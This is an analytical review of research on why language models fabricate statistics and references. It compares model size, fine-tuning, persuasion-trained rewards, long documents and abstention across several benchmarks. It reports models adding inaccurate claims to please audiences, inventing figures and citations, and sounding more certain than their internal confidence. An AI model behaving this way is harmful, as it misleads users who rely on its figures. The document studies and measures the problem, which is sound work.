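Kalai and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from studies in which training on human or AI feedback reduced hallucinations such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But these are false claims that many people repeat, and a model can learn to reject them one by one. An invented bicycle statistic for Eastmere is not a claim people already repeat, so training against popular falsehoods may do little to prevent it.

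### Rewards from an audience

Many people who judge a model's answers have no answer key. They may prefer answers with many facts and figures, and they may not check whether the figures are true. Training a model to please them could therefore reward it for making more claims, including false ones.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. The researchers had a model with web search check 466,769 factual claims from these conversations. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The study covers every kind of checkable claim and gives no separate rate for figures.

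Conversations with more claims changed more minds, and those with the most claims tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a conversation combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would contain 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The study averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of 0.9. Most of this sevenfold increase comes from making four times as many claims, and the rest from the higher error rate.

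In one condition, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. This suggests that people are persuaded by the number of claims a model makes, and that false claims are a by-product.

The models in these comparisons received different instructions as well as different training. To isolate the effect of a reward, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, a Llama model generated at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This increased the Llama models' persuasiveness by 2.3 points and added about one claim per conversation, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. These results show what kind of replies such a reward favours. The method does not change the Llama model's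 parameters, however, so fine-tuning with the same reward could have a larger or smaller effect.

Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations raised their share of accurate claims by 4.9 points but did not reliably make them more persuasive. One possible reason for the gain in accuracy is that most of these conversations came from larger models, which were both more persuasive and more accurate in this study.

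Accuracy changed much more between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as equal in size, so the difference would have to come from OpenAI's later training. OpenAI has not disclosed what that training was, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it rewarded claims that please an audience.

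In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a simulated audience's choices. The models wrote product advertisements, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts based on news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who chose between them. El and Zou then used LoRA to train the model on the messages the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave.

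GPT-4o checked messages about new products, candidates and articles for false or misleading content. The table gives the share it flagged.

| Task and problem | Model | Before tuning | Preferred messages | With text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
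| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 messages in a test set of 1,024. Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter, even though its posts became more popular with the simulated audience. Training Qwen on the preferred sales messages increased misrepresentation but hardly improved its messages' success with customers. Popularity and false content therefore rose together in most cases but not all.

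The study compares each tuned model with its starting model, so some of the increase may have come from training a model on its own messages, whatever the audience thought of them. Training a version on randomly chosen messages would separate this effect from that of the audience's preferences.

One of El and Zou's examples contains an altered death toll, though they did not count altered figures. A news article about a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta reported at least 78 deaths and 180 injuries. Before tuning, the model's post said the attack had injured many people and gave no numbers. After the model was trained on preferred messages, its post gave both numbers correctly. After it was trained with text feedback, its post said the bomb had killed 80.

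Both tuned versions added figures that the original post had left out, and one included a wrong figure. That resembles the change in Li and Liu's summaries, though a single example can't show that it is typical. The "80" is unfaithful to the article, but it may not be strictly fabricated, because "at least 78" allows a higher count and a later report might have given 80.

### How a habit of answering combines with size

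A small model and a large one could learn the same habit of answering and still fabricate at very different rates. Suppose that users ask for 100 statistics. The small model holds 30 of them and the large one 70, and any answer about a statistic that a model lacks is a fabrication. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics it lacks | 70 | 30 |
| Fabrications if it answers 20% of those | 14 | 6 |
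| Fabrications if it answers 90% of those | 63 | 27 |

If fine-tuning moves both models from 20% to 90%, it adds 49 fabrications for the small model and 21 for the large one. The gap grows from 8 to 36, although the tuning changed both models' behavior equally. Tuning can therefore harm small models more, even if nothing about it depends on size. If both models always abstained when they lacked a figure, neither would fabricate, and their difference in knowledge would affect only the number of useful answers.

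This assumes that small and large models learn the habit to the same degree, which may be wrong. A larger model might be better at detecting when it lacks information, or it might learn the habit from fewer examples.

Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned open models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters on the same 100,000 general conversations, and the larger models made reliably more accurate claims. But differences in training could outweigh size. In one of their experiments, more than 30% of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were inaccurate, about the same share as for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters that they had tuned themselves. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for the much older GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.5.

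A larger model's extra knowledge should help less when the problem is that fine-tuning has taught it to include a particular figure in every summary. If it has learned always to mention operating cash flow and the extract doesn't give it, the larger model can't copy the figure any more than a smaller one can. It might recall Nvidia's true cash flow, but for a company whose accounts have never been public, it would have to invent an amount, as the small model did, or leave the sentence out.

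## Figures that should come from a supplied text

When a figure is in the prompt, a model doesn't need to have memorised it, but it can still get the figure wrong in several ways. Suppose Eastmere's council report contains this table, and a user asks what share of households owned a bicycle in 2023:

| Households with at least one | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 38.6% | 41.3% |
| Car | 71.2% | 68.9% |

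The model has to find the right row and column, copy 41.3%, and keep the figure attached to its unit, year and subject. If the user asks for the change since 2019, the model also has to subtract. If the user asks about scooters, the model should not give a figure, because the report has none for them.

| Step | Possible error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Find the row | Wrong row | "68.9% owned a bicycle in 2023" |
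| Find the column | Wrong year | "38.6% owned a bicycle in 2023" |
| Choose between similar figures | Near miss | "41.9%", which the report gives for the town centre only |
| Copy the figure | A stored value overrides the text | "34%", a national figure from the model's training text |
| Compute and keep the unit | Wrong unit | "Ownership rose by 2.7%" (it rose by 2.7 percentage points, or 7.0%) |
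| Stop if the figure is missing | Fabrication | "12.4% owned a scooter" |

Only the scooter figure has no source. The others are real figures, or the result of a correct subtraction, with the wrong label. A simple text search would find the first three in the source and miss the error. Li and Liu's tuned models made the same kind of error as the scooter figure when they put sums of money into summaries of filings that contained none.

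### Near misses in World Bank reports

In *AfriEconQA*, Ajayi, Alaba and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about 204 World Bank reports on African economies. These reports repeat the same indicator for different years, countries and forecasts, so a model has many chances to give a figure for the wrong one. Each model answered with no text, with a short passage that supports the answer, and with five extracts that a search program had retrieved from the reports (*retrieval-augmented generation*).

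The reference answer to a question about Somalia's inflation rate in 2024 was 5.6%. A model answered 5.6% when given the supporting passage, but when given the retrieved extracts it answered that inflation "averaged 5.5 percent in 2024". Ajayi and colleagues explain that 5.6% was the rate in December, while the 5.5% came from a nearby paragraph about averages. But the question doesn't specify December, and an economist might well have given the average too.

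Two other cases are clearer errors. For Ghana's projected poverty rate in 2025, the model gave 53.8%, which was a planning target, instead of 53.3%. For Malawi's GDP loss by 2050, it gave 15.7%, which belonged to a different climate scenario, instead of 15.8%.

The benchmark's exact-match score accepts numerical answers within 1% of the reference, a tolerance meant to allow for rounding. The Ghana answer is 0.9% too high and the Malawi answer 0.6% too low, so both should count as correct even though the figures have the wrong meaning. The Somalia answer is the easiest of the three to defend, but it is 1.8% too low and fails.

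The search program was a large source of error. For 96% of questions, at least one of the five extracts it returned came from the right report, but the extracts contained the passage with the evidence for only about 50%. Without that passage, a model that copies a figure exactly from the extracts can still give the wrong one.

The next table shows results for the benchmark's factoid questions, which mostly ask for exact values. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words an answer shares with the reference.

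| Model | No text | Supporting passage | Retrieved extracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.032 | 0.452 | 0.705 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.030 | 0.572 | 0.689 |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 0.117 | 0.504 | 0.707 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.173 | 0.825 | 0.761 |

A supplied text should narrow the gap between small and large models, because it provides the facts that a small model did not store. Gemma came close to GPT-5.5 when given retrieved extracts, but fell far behind when given the supporting passage, even though that passage should have made the figure easier to find.

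The instructions may explain part of this, because they told models to reply "Information not provided" if the text lacked the answer, and the passages averaged only 29 words. Ajayi and colleagues report that fragmentary evidence led models to refuse. Some of the low scores may reflect refusals rather than wrong figures, and the word-overlap score doesn't distinguish the two. Qwen and DeepSeek also did worse with the passage than with the extracts, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest model.

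### Several sizes of one family

The four models in AfriEconQA come from four companies, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models, including models of several sizes from the same families. Roig filled a database with invented entities and facts, then used templates to turn it into documents, so every question has a known answer that no model could have learned in training.

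Some questions asked for a fact stated in one document, and others required the model to combine documents, for instance by counting or adding. A third group were traps, which asked about an entity that didn't exist or a detail missing from a document. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions for which a model made up an answer. The traps covered all kinds of facts, and Roig gives no separate rate for figures.

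The table gives results for documents totalling 32,000 tokens, with each model at the randomness setting that gave its best overall accuracy.

| Model | Stated facts, correct | Combined facts, correct | Trap questions, fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 34.2% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 72.6% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 85.7% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% | 42.5% | 57.4% |
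| Qwen3 8B | 81.8% | 42.3% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 82.8% | 43.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.9% | 80.6% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 | 88.2% | 75.6% | 25.9% |

Larger models were clearly better at finding facts stated in the text, even though stored knowledge was no help here, so they must have some advantage in reading. The gap was wider still when models had to combine facts, which is closer to what a user needs from a table of statistics. A small model may copy a single cell correctly and then get a total wrong.

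The results for trap questions are less consistent. Llama's 70B model found stated facts far more reliably than the 8B model, but it also fabricated more often. In the Qwen3 family, fabrication fell with size, mostly between 4B and 8B.

Roig concludes that a model's family predicts fabrication better than its size does, and describes the rates for Llama 8B and 405B as comparable, which understates a difference of 13 percentage points. The data fit a weaker claim better. Within a family, larger models usually fabricated less, but training could matter as much as size. Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507, in the last row of the table, is good evidence for this. It is a later release with the same number of parameters as Qwen3 4B, but it fabricated less than half as often, an improvement nearly as large as moving from 4B to 32B.

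Total parameter count is also a rough measure of size. Qwen3 Next has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for any one token. It fabricated answers to 7.0% of trap questions, compared with 21.4% for Qwen 2.5 72B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

### Longer documents

Roig repeated the test with 128,000 and 200,000 tokens of documents. The next table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate across the randomness settings. Users wouldn't know the best setting in advance, so they could see higher rates.

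| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | Not tested |
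| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.5% | 30.6% | Not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate of all 35 models at 32,000 tokens, where the median was about 25%. Its successor, GLM 4.6, also did well at that length but made up answers to more than two-thirds of the trap questions at 200,000 tokens. A bank testing GLM 4.6 only on a short filing would not have found this problem.

Longer documents also changed the effect of size. At 200,000 tokens, the 4B Qwen model fabricated less often than the 235B one. The gap in fabrication rate between Llama 8B and 405B shrank from 13 points to less than 2 at 128,000 tokens, partly because the 8B model's rate fell. That fall may not be an improvement, because with greedy decoding the 8B model got stuck in endless repetition on 14% of all questions at this length, and a model that never finishes an answer has fewer chances to fabricate one.

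These rates may depend heavily on the details of the test. Roig's earlier study, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), used the same method with fewer questions. It reports a fabrication rate of 40.9% for Qwen3 Next at 32,000 tokens, against 7.0% in the later study. GLM 4.5 had no fabrications in the earlier test. GLM 4.6's performance collapses at 200,000 tokens in both studies, but nobody has yet replicated the findings with a different method.

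### When the text lacks the answer

Roig's traps include questions about things that don't exist, but users more often ask about something real that the retrieved text doesn't cover. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context *sufficient* if it contains enough information to construct a plausible answer. After Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples, they used it to apply this definition automatically. They then compared how several models answered general questions with sufficient and insufficient contexts.

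The larger models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) usually answered correctly when the text contained enough information, while Mistral 3 and Gemma 2 often gave a wrong answer or none. When the text didn't contain enough information, even the larger models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The models differ in more than size, but the pattern resembles Roig's result for Llama 70B, which found facts well and fabricated often.

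Adding retrieved text made the models abstain less. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini's from 100% to 18.6% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is an improvement, because the text often supplied the answer. But Joren and colleagues suggest that any text may make a model more confident, even text that doesn't answer the question.

A rule of refusing whenever the text is insufficient would also block correct answers. Leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, sometimes because they had learned the answer in training and sometimes because it was easy to guess, as with a yes-or-no question. Guesses at exact statistics are rarely right, so the rule would probably block fewer correct answers to questions about them.

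Joren and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples that included "I don't know". The tuned models often gave more correct answers, but they still hallucinated more often than they abstained. In some tests with Mistral 3, tuning increased abstention but reduced the number of correct answers.

### When stored knowledge competes with the text

A model may write a different figure from memory even when the supplied text contains the right one. This appears to be uncommon in simple cases. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single supplied text at least 94% of the time, even for facts in the highest-certainty group. The paper also cites two ways copying can fail. Attention heads may stop attending to the text while the model writes, or feed-forward layers may overwrite the text's content with stored knowledge.

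The opposite error also occurs. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a study by Cheng and colleagues (2024) of six models that could answer a question correctly without a text. When the researchers added a passage, the models did not use the stored answer in more than 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. A model that can correctly state a country's unemployment rate could therefore fail to do so because the prompt contains a report about something else.

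*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of models in three families. Given a short false statement, the tuned versions followed it less often and relied more on stored knowledge. Disregarding a false statement is sensible, but a tuned model might be just as likely to disregard a correct, recently revised figure in a table, since a table cell is also short and comes with no supporting argument. The experiment didn't test this.

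Fine-tuning can also teach a model to ignore the supplied text. If a training example pairs a paragraph about France with the question "What is the capital?", the model can answer from memory, so training may strengthen recall instead of reading. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a study by Goyal and colleagues (2024) in which such examples substantially increased a model's reliance on stored knowledge when it could already give a large proportion of the training answers from memory.

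A 70B model could answer more of the examples in a given training set from memory than a 7B model could, so the same tuning might train it to neglect the supplied text more. This is an inference from the mechanism, but it is a reason not to assume that a larger model will always be more faithful to the text after the same tuning.

Training examples that require a model to use a supplied text seem to be scarce. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found few of them in any of three instruction-tuning datasets. Adding more can make a model worse at following instructions. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), researchers tuned Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text, and the model became more faithful to its texts, but its score for following instructions fell by 37.9%.

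### Summaries on public leaderboards

The best-known evidence that small models can be faithful to a text comes from a leaderboard run by the software company Vectara. Each model summarises the same articles, and a detection program checks each summary for material the article doesn't support. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that the program flags, excluding articles the model declined to summarise.

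On the original version of the test, a small tuned model once matched a far larger one. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* reported hallucination rates of 2.8% for Neural Chat 7B and 3% for GPT-4. Intel had made Neural Chat by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on preferences between answers. The test had about 1,000 articles, so the difference was roughly two summaries. Intel was promoting its own model, but even a tie would contradict the idea that small tuned models must be less faithful.

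Vectara later replaced the test with a harder one of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. When the new test launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. Flash-Lite is presumably much smaller than Pro, though Google hasn't published the sizes of its models. dev.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* lists a more recent update, from May 2026.

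The rules may disadvantage models that have learned more facts. The prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, so a model that adds a true background fact can fail in the same way as one that invents a figure.

A second leaderboard, FaithJudge, uses a language model as the judge and gives it examples of hallucinations that people have annotated. It covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), the hallucination rate was 17.0% for Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, 16.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 20.7% for Qwen2.5 72B. Having three times as many parameters made little difference, though these models also come from different companies.

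Neither leaderboard gives a separate rate for figures, and a good score for summaries may not carry over to questions about statistics. A model can select which figures to include in a summary and omit a table it can't interpret, but when a user asks for Somalia's inflation rate in 2024, it has to find that figure or respond that it can't.

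## Small tuned models and larger general models compared

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) tests a small and a large model from each of three model families, before and after scientific fine-tuning, so its results can separate the effect of size from that of tuning.

The SciFactCheck benchmark has 2,500 prompts, each naming a scientific concept, split equally among five fields, including engineering, the life sciences and the humanities. For each prompt, a model wrote a 200-word paragraph about the concept from memory, then listed references to support it. The researchers tested 18 models, including seven with extra training on scientific material, and paired each of those seven with its starting model.

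SciFactCheck does not measure fabricated figures. Models were instructed to leave "numbers" out of the paragraph. The word probably refers to reference numbers, since it appears in a list with citations, brackets and footnotes, but a model that took it literally would have written no statistics. The references are therefore the more useful part of the test. Like an obscure statistic, a reference is exact, usually rare in training text and hard to guess.

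### Science-tuned models and their starting models

The *support score* is roughly the share of a paragraph's claims that a program found support for in a published survey of the topic, with a deduction for very short paragraphs. The *valid-citation score* depends on how many of the listed references exist, with a deduction for listing fewer than five. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

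| Starting model → science-tuned version | Support score | Valid-citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 |
| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 |
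| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 |

The valid-citation score fell in all seven pairs. The support score barely changed in the Tulu pairs but fell by 0.05 to 0.07 in the Qwen pairs.

The kind of training may explain this difference. SciTulu's developers used only supervised fine-tuning, on a mixture of scientific and general instructions. SciLitLLM and S1-Base also went through further pretraining on large collections of scientific text, which gives a model many more chances to overwrite what it had learned. Abu Ahmad and colleagues did not control for training methods, so this is only one possibility. SciLitLLM also wrote shorter paragraphs than Qwen2.5, which could have lowered its score somewhat. Shorter paragraphs can't explain the drop in S1-Base's score, because its paragraphs were longer than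 Qwen3's.

The support score is weak evidence. The program behind it agreed with human judges on 61% of the claims worth checking in a sample, which is hardly better than chance (kappa = 0.05). A second program, which checks claims against web search results, agreed with them on 69% (kappa = 0.27), but the judges had seen the same search results. Abu Ahmad and colleagues ran this second program on only three of the pairs. By its measure, SciLitLLM 7B was again worse than its starting model and SciTulu 70B was about the same, but OpenScholar was slightly better than Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the support score had put it slightly behind.

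The program that looks up references is more dependable. It gave the right verdict on 90% of 115 references the researchers checked by hand.

### Splitting the gap

The original claim compares a small tuned model with a large untuned one, which here means SciTulu 7B and Tulu 2 70B. On valid citations, the large untuned model is ahead by 0.300 − 0.013 = 0.287. The gap splits in two ways:

0.287 = 0.046 (tuning the small model) + 0.241 (size, before tuning)

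0.287 = 0.123 (tuning the large model) + 0.164 (size, after tuning)

Tuning accounts for 16% of the gap calculated one way and 43% calculated the other, because it did more damage at one model size than at the other. The gap in support score is only 0.024, and nearly all of it comes from size.

The next table does the same for all three families. In each row, the two columns after the gap column add up to the gap, and so do the last two columns. A negative number means the change went the other way.

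| Family and score | Gap | Tuning, small model | Size, untuned models | Tuning, large model | Size, tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 7B and 70B, citations | 0.287 | 0.046 | 0.241 | 0.123 | 0.164 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, citations | 0.111 | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.045 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3 8B and 32B, citations | 0.209 | 0.110 | 0.099 | 0.142 | 0.067 |
| Tulu 7B and 70B, support | 0.024 | −0.005 | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
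| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, support | 0.069 | 0.054 | 0.015 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3 8B and 32B, support | 0.055 | 0.066 | −0.011 | 0.052 | 0.003 |

For support, the Qwen gaps come almost entirely from tuning and the Tulu gap from size. This is partly because the Tulu models differ tenfold in size, while the Qwen models differ only twofold or fourfold. A study of only one family could easily have attributed the gap to either tuning or size, depending on the family.

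If tuning harmed small models more than large ones, the damage should be larger in the "small model" column than in the "large model" column. That happened in only one of the six rows. The citation rows are not a fair test, though, because Tulu 2 7B started at 0.059 and its score could not fall much. In relative terms, its score fell by 78%, compared with 41% for the 70B model.

### Fewer references or more false ones?

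A low valid-citation score can mean that a model made up its references or that it gave very few. If a model lists n references and v of them exist, its score for that prompt is

2v / (n + 5)

as long as v is no more than 5. Five references of which two exist score 0.40. Two references that both exist score 0.57, although neither is fabricated. A model that lists nothing scores zero.

SciTulu 7B listed an average of 0.2 references per prompt. It tended to repeat the two example references from the instructions, which Abu Ahmad and colleagues did not count. Even if all the references it listed had been real, its score could not have been much above 0.07.

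The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many references were real. Tulu 2 70B scored 0.300 and listed 5.1 references on average, so about 1.5 were real (v ≈ 0.300 × 10.1 / 2), or about 30%. The estimate treats every prompt as average, so small differences in the last column are not meaningful.

| Starting model → science-tuned version | References per prompt | Estimated share that exist |
|---|---|---|
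| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | 1.1 → 0.2 | 16% → 17% |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 5.1 → 2.1 | 30% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM 7B | 8.0 → 5.6 | 20% → 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM 14B | 5.7 → 5.5 | 30% → 27% |
| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base 8B | 12.5 → 5.9 | 19% → 15% |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base 32B | 7.7 → 5.7 | 31% → 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 9.3 → 5.7 | 31% → 31% |

Every tuned model listed fewer references than its starting model, and in four of the seven pairs a reference was about as likely to exist after tuning as before. That likelihood fell clearly only in the S1-Base pairs. Most of the drop in the Tulu scores therefore seems to come from tuned models listing fewer references, which is not fabrication.

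Size made a more consistent difference. In all three families, the larger model had a higher estimated share of real references than the smaller one, both before and after tuning.

These estimates support the original claim if false references are measured as a share of all references, but not if they are counted per prompt. About 83% of the references from SciTulu 7B, the small tuned model, were false, compared with about 70% of those from Tulu 2 70B. But SciTulu 7B produced about 0.2 false references per prompt, and Tulu 2 70B produced about 3.6.

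The comparison also depends on the model family. OpenScholar 8B, another small tuned model, had a slightly higher valid-citation score than the untuned Tulu 2 70B (0.327 against 0.300). Tulu 2 is an older model, so the difference is as much evidence of progress between generations as of tuning.

### Confidence and wording

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also compared each model's internal confidence with the certainty of its wording. They measured internal confidence as the average log probability of the tokens a model wrote, and they measured wording with a program that rates how certain a sentence sounds on a scale from 1 to 6.

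As a group, the science-tuned models were less confident internally but worded their claims more assertively. The researchers think that fine-tuning teaches a model the style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. A statistic stated in that style would seem better supported than it is.

The general and tuned models differed only slightly in log probability and wording score. The median log probability was −0.125 for general models and −0.154 for tuned ones, or a typical token probability of about 88% and 86%. The wording scores were 4.84 and 4.87, respectively.

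The combination of lower internal confidence and more assertive wording is also less general than the group averages suggest. Only two of the seven pairs, SciTulu 7B and S1-Base 8B, clearly show both. Internal confidence fell in all four pairs with 7 or 8 billion parameters but rose in all three larger pairs. In the Tulu family, for example, the typical token probability fell from about 85% to 80% at 7B and rose from about 81% to 84% at 70B. Wording became clearly more assertive in the Tulu and Qwen3 pairs and slightly less so in the Qwen2.5 pairs.

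Both of those models are small, so tuning may well widen the gap between a model's confidence and its wording more in small models than in large ones. But the confidence measure may be a poor indicator of truth, since Yeh and colleagues found that improbable tokens are only a weak sign of hallucination.

### Knowing more and guessing less

SciFactCheck gives little information about abstention because the models almost never declined to write a paragraph. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested abstention directly in *AA-Omniscience* by asking 36 models 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and business. They gave the models no web search and told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

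The answers are short and exact, and some are numbers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as wrong. Jackson and colleagues do not report a separate result for numerical questions.

Their *hallucination rate* has an unusual denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partially correct answers + abstentions)

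The rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. A model that knows very little can still do well on this measure.

Among models with published sizes, larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 beat models of similar or larger size on the overall score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Size apparently helps a model know the answer, but something else, probably training, determines how it responds when it doesn't know.

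Results for four commercial models show how much the denominator matters. The last two columns and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus are calculated from the published results.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
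| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |

Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, but Haiku is presumably much smaller than Opus. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers than any other model in the table, and less than half as many as GPT-5. But when it did answer, it was wrong more than half the time, slightly more often than GPT-5 was.

More recent results show that both very small and very large models can have low hallucination rates. On a later edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so it must have abstained on nearly everything. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Several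 changes since 2025 could explain these gains, and the editions are hard to compare because v1.1 removed the easiest questions.

### Larger models that write more

A larger model may also give longer answers. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on nine tasks. One task has 1,780 requests for references that support a false claim, such as that shaking hands can't spread coronavirus. The best response is to give no references.

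The table splits each model's result into three factors. Multiplying the first three columns gives the last one.

| Model | Requests answered | References per answer | Share fabricated | Fabricated references per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82% | 1.4 | 72% | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 1.7 | 73% | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B | 81% | 3.8 | 73% | 2.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 2.1 | 61% | 0.97 |
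| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 3.0 | 53% | 1.16 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 3.0 | 32% | 0.46 |
| Alpaca 7B | 3% | about 2 | 69% | 0.04 |

Llama 2 70B fabricated nearly three times as many references as Llama 2 7B because it listed more references when it answered. It did not answer more often, and its references were no more likely to be false. Larger size therefore appears to make models worse when measured by the number of fabricated references, but appears to make no difference when measured by the share of references that are fabricated.

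In the Llama 3 family, the 70B model fabricated a smaller share of its references than the 8B model, but it gave enough additional references that it fabricated more in total.

Alpaca 7B, a small instruction-tuned model, produced the fewest fabricated references because it answered almost every request without listing any. Ravichander and colleagues count a response with no references as an abstention, whatever the reason. When Alpaca did list references, they were about as unreliable as Llama 2's.

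Biographies give a similar result. About 51% of the facts Llama 2 7B wrote were false, compared with 34% for the 70B model. The 70B model still wrote more false facts in total (5,995 against 4,749), even though it declined about a third of the requests. In the Llama 3 family, the larger model had both a lower share and a lower total.

Model size had no consistent effect on how often models answered prompts that asked for more items than exist, such as 41 American states that end in "b". Llama 2 answered 50% of these prompts at 7B, 95% at 13B and 80% at 70B. Llama 3 answered 52% at 8B and 55% at 70B. These rates should fall with size if larger models are simply better at detecting impossible requests.

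All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the tasks requires a statistic. The closest is a set of counting questions, such as how many planets have names that start with "m". About 80% of the items in the answers were wrong at every size of Llama 2, and the share fell from 86% to 69% between the two sizes of Llama 3. But each answer also lists the things counted, so most of the items checked were names.

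### Repeating or inventing

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) gives the best reason to think that larger models fabricate more. It examines what a model does when it runs out of facts. One of the main test subjects was Pythia, a family of pretrained models in eight sizes, all trained on the same data in the same way, which makes it an unusually clean test of the effect of size.

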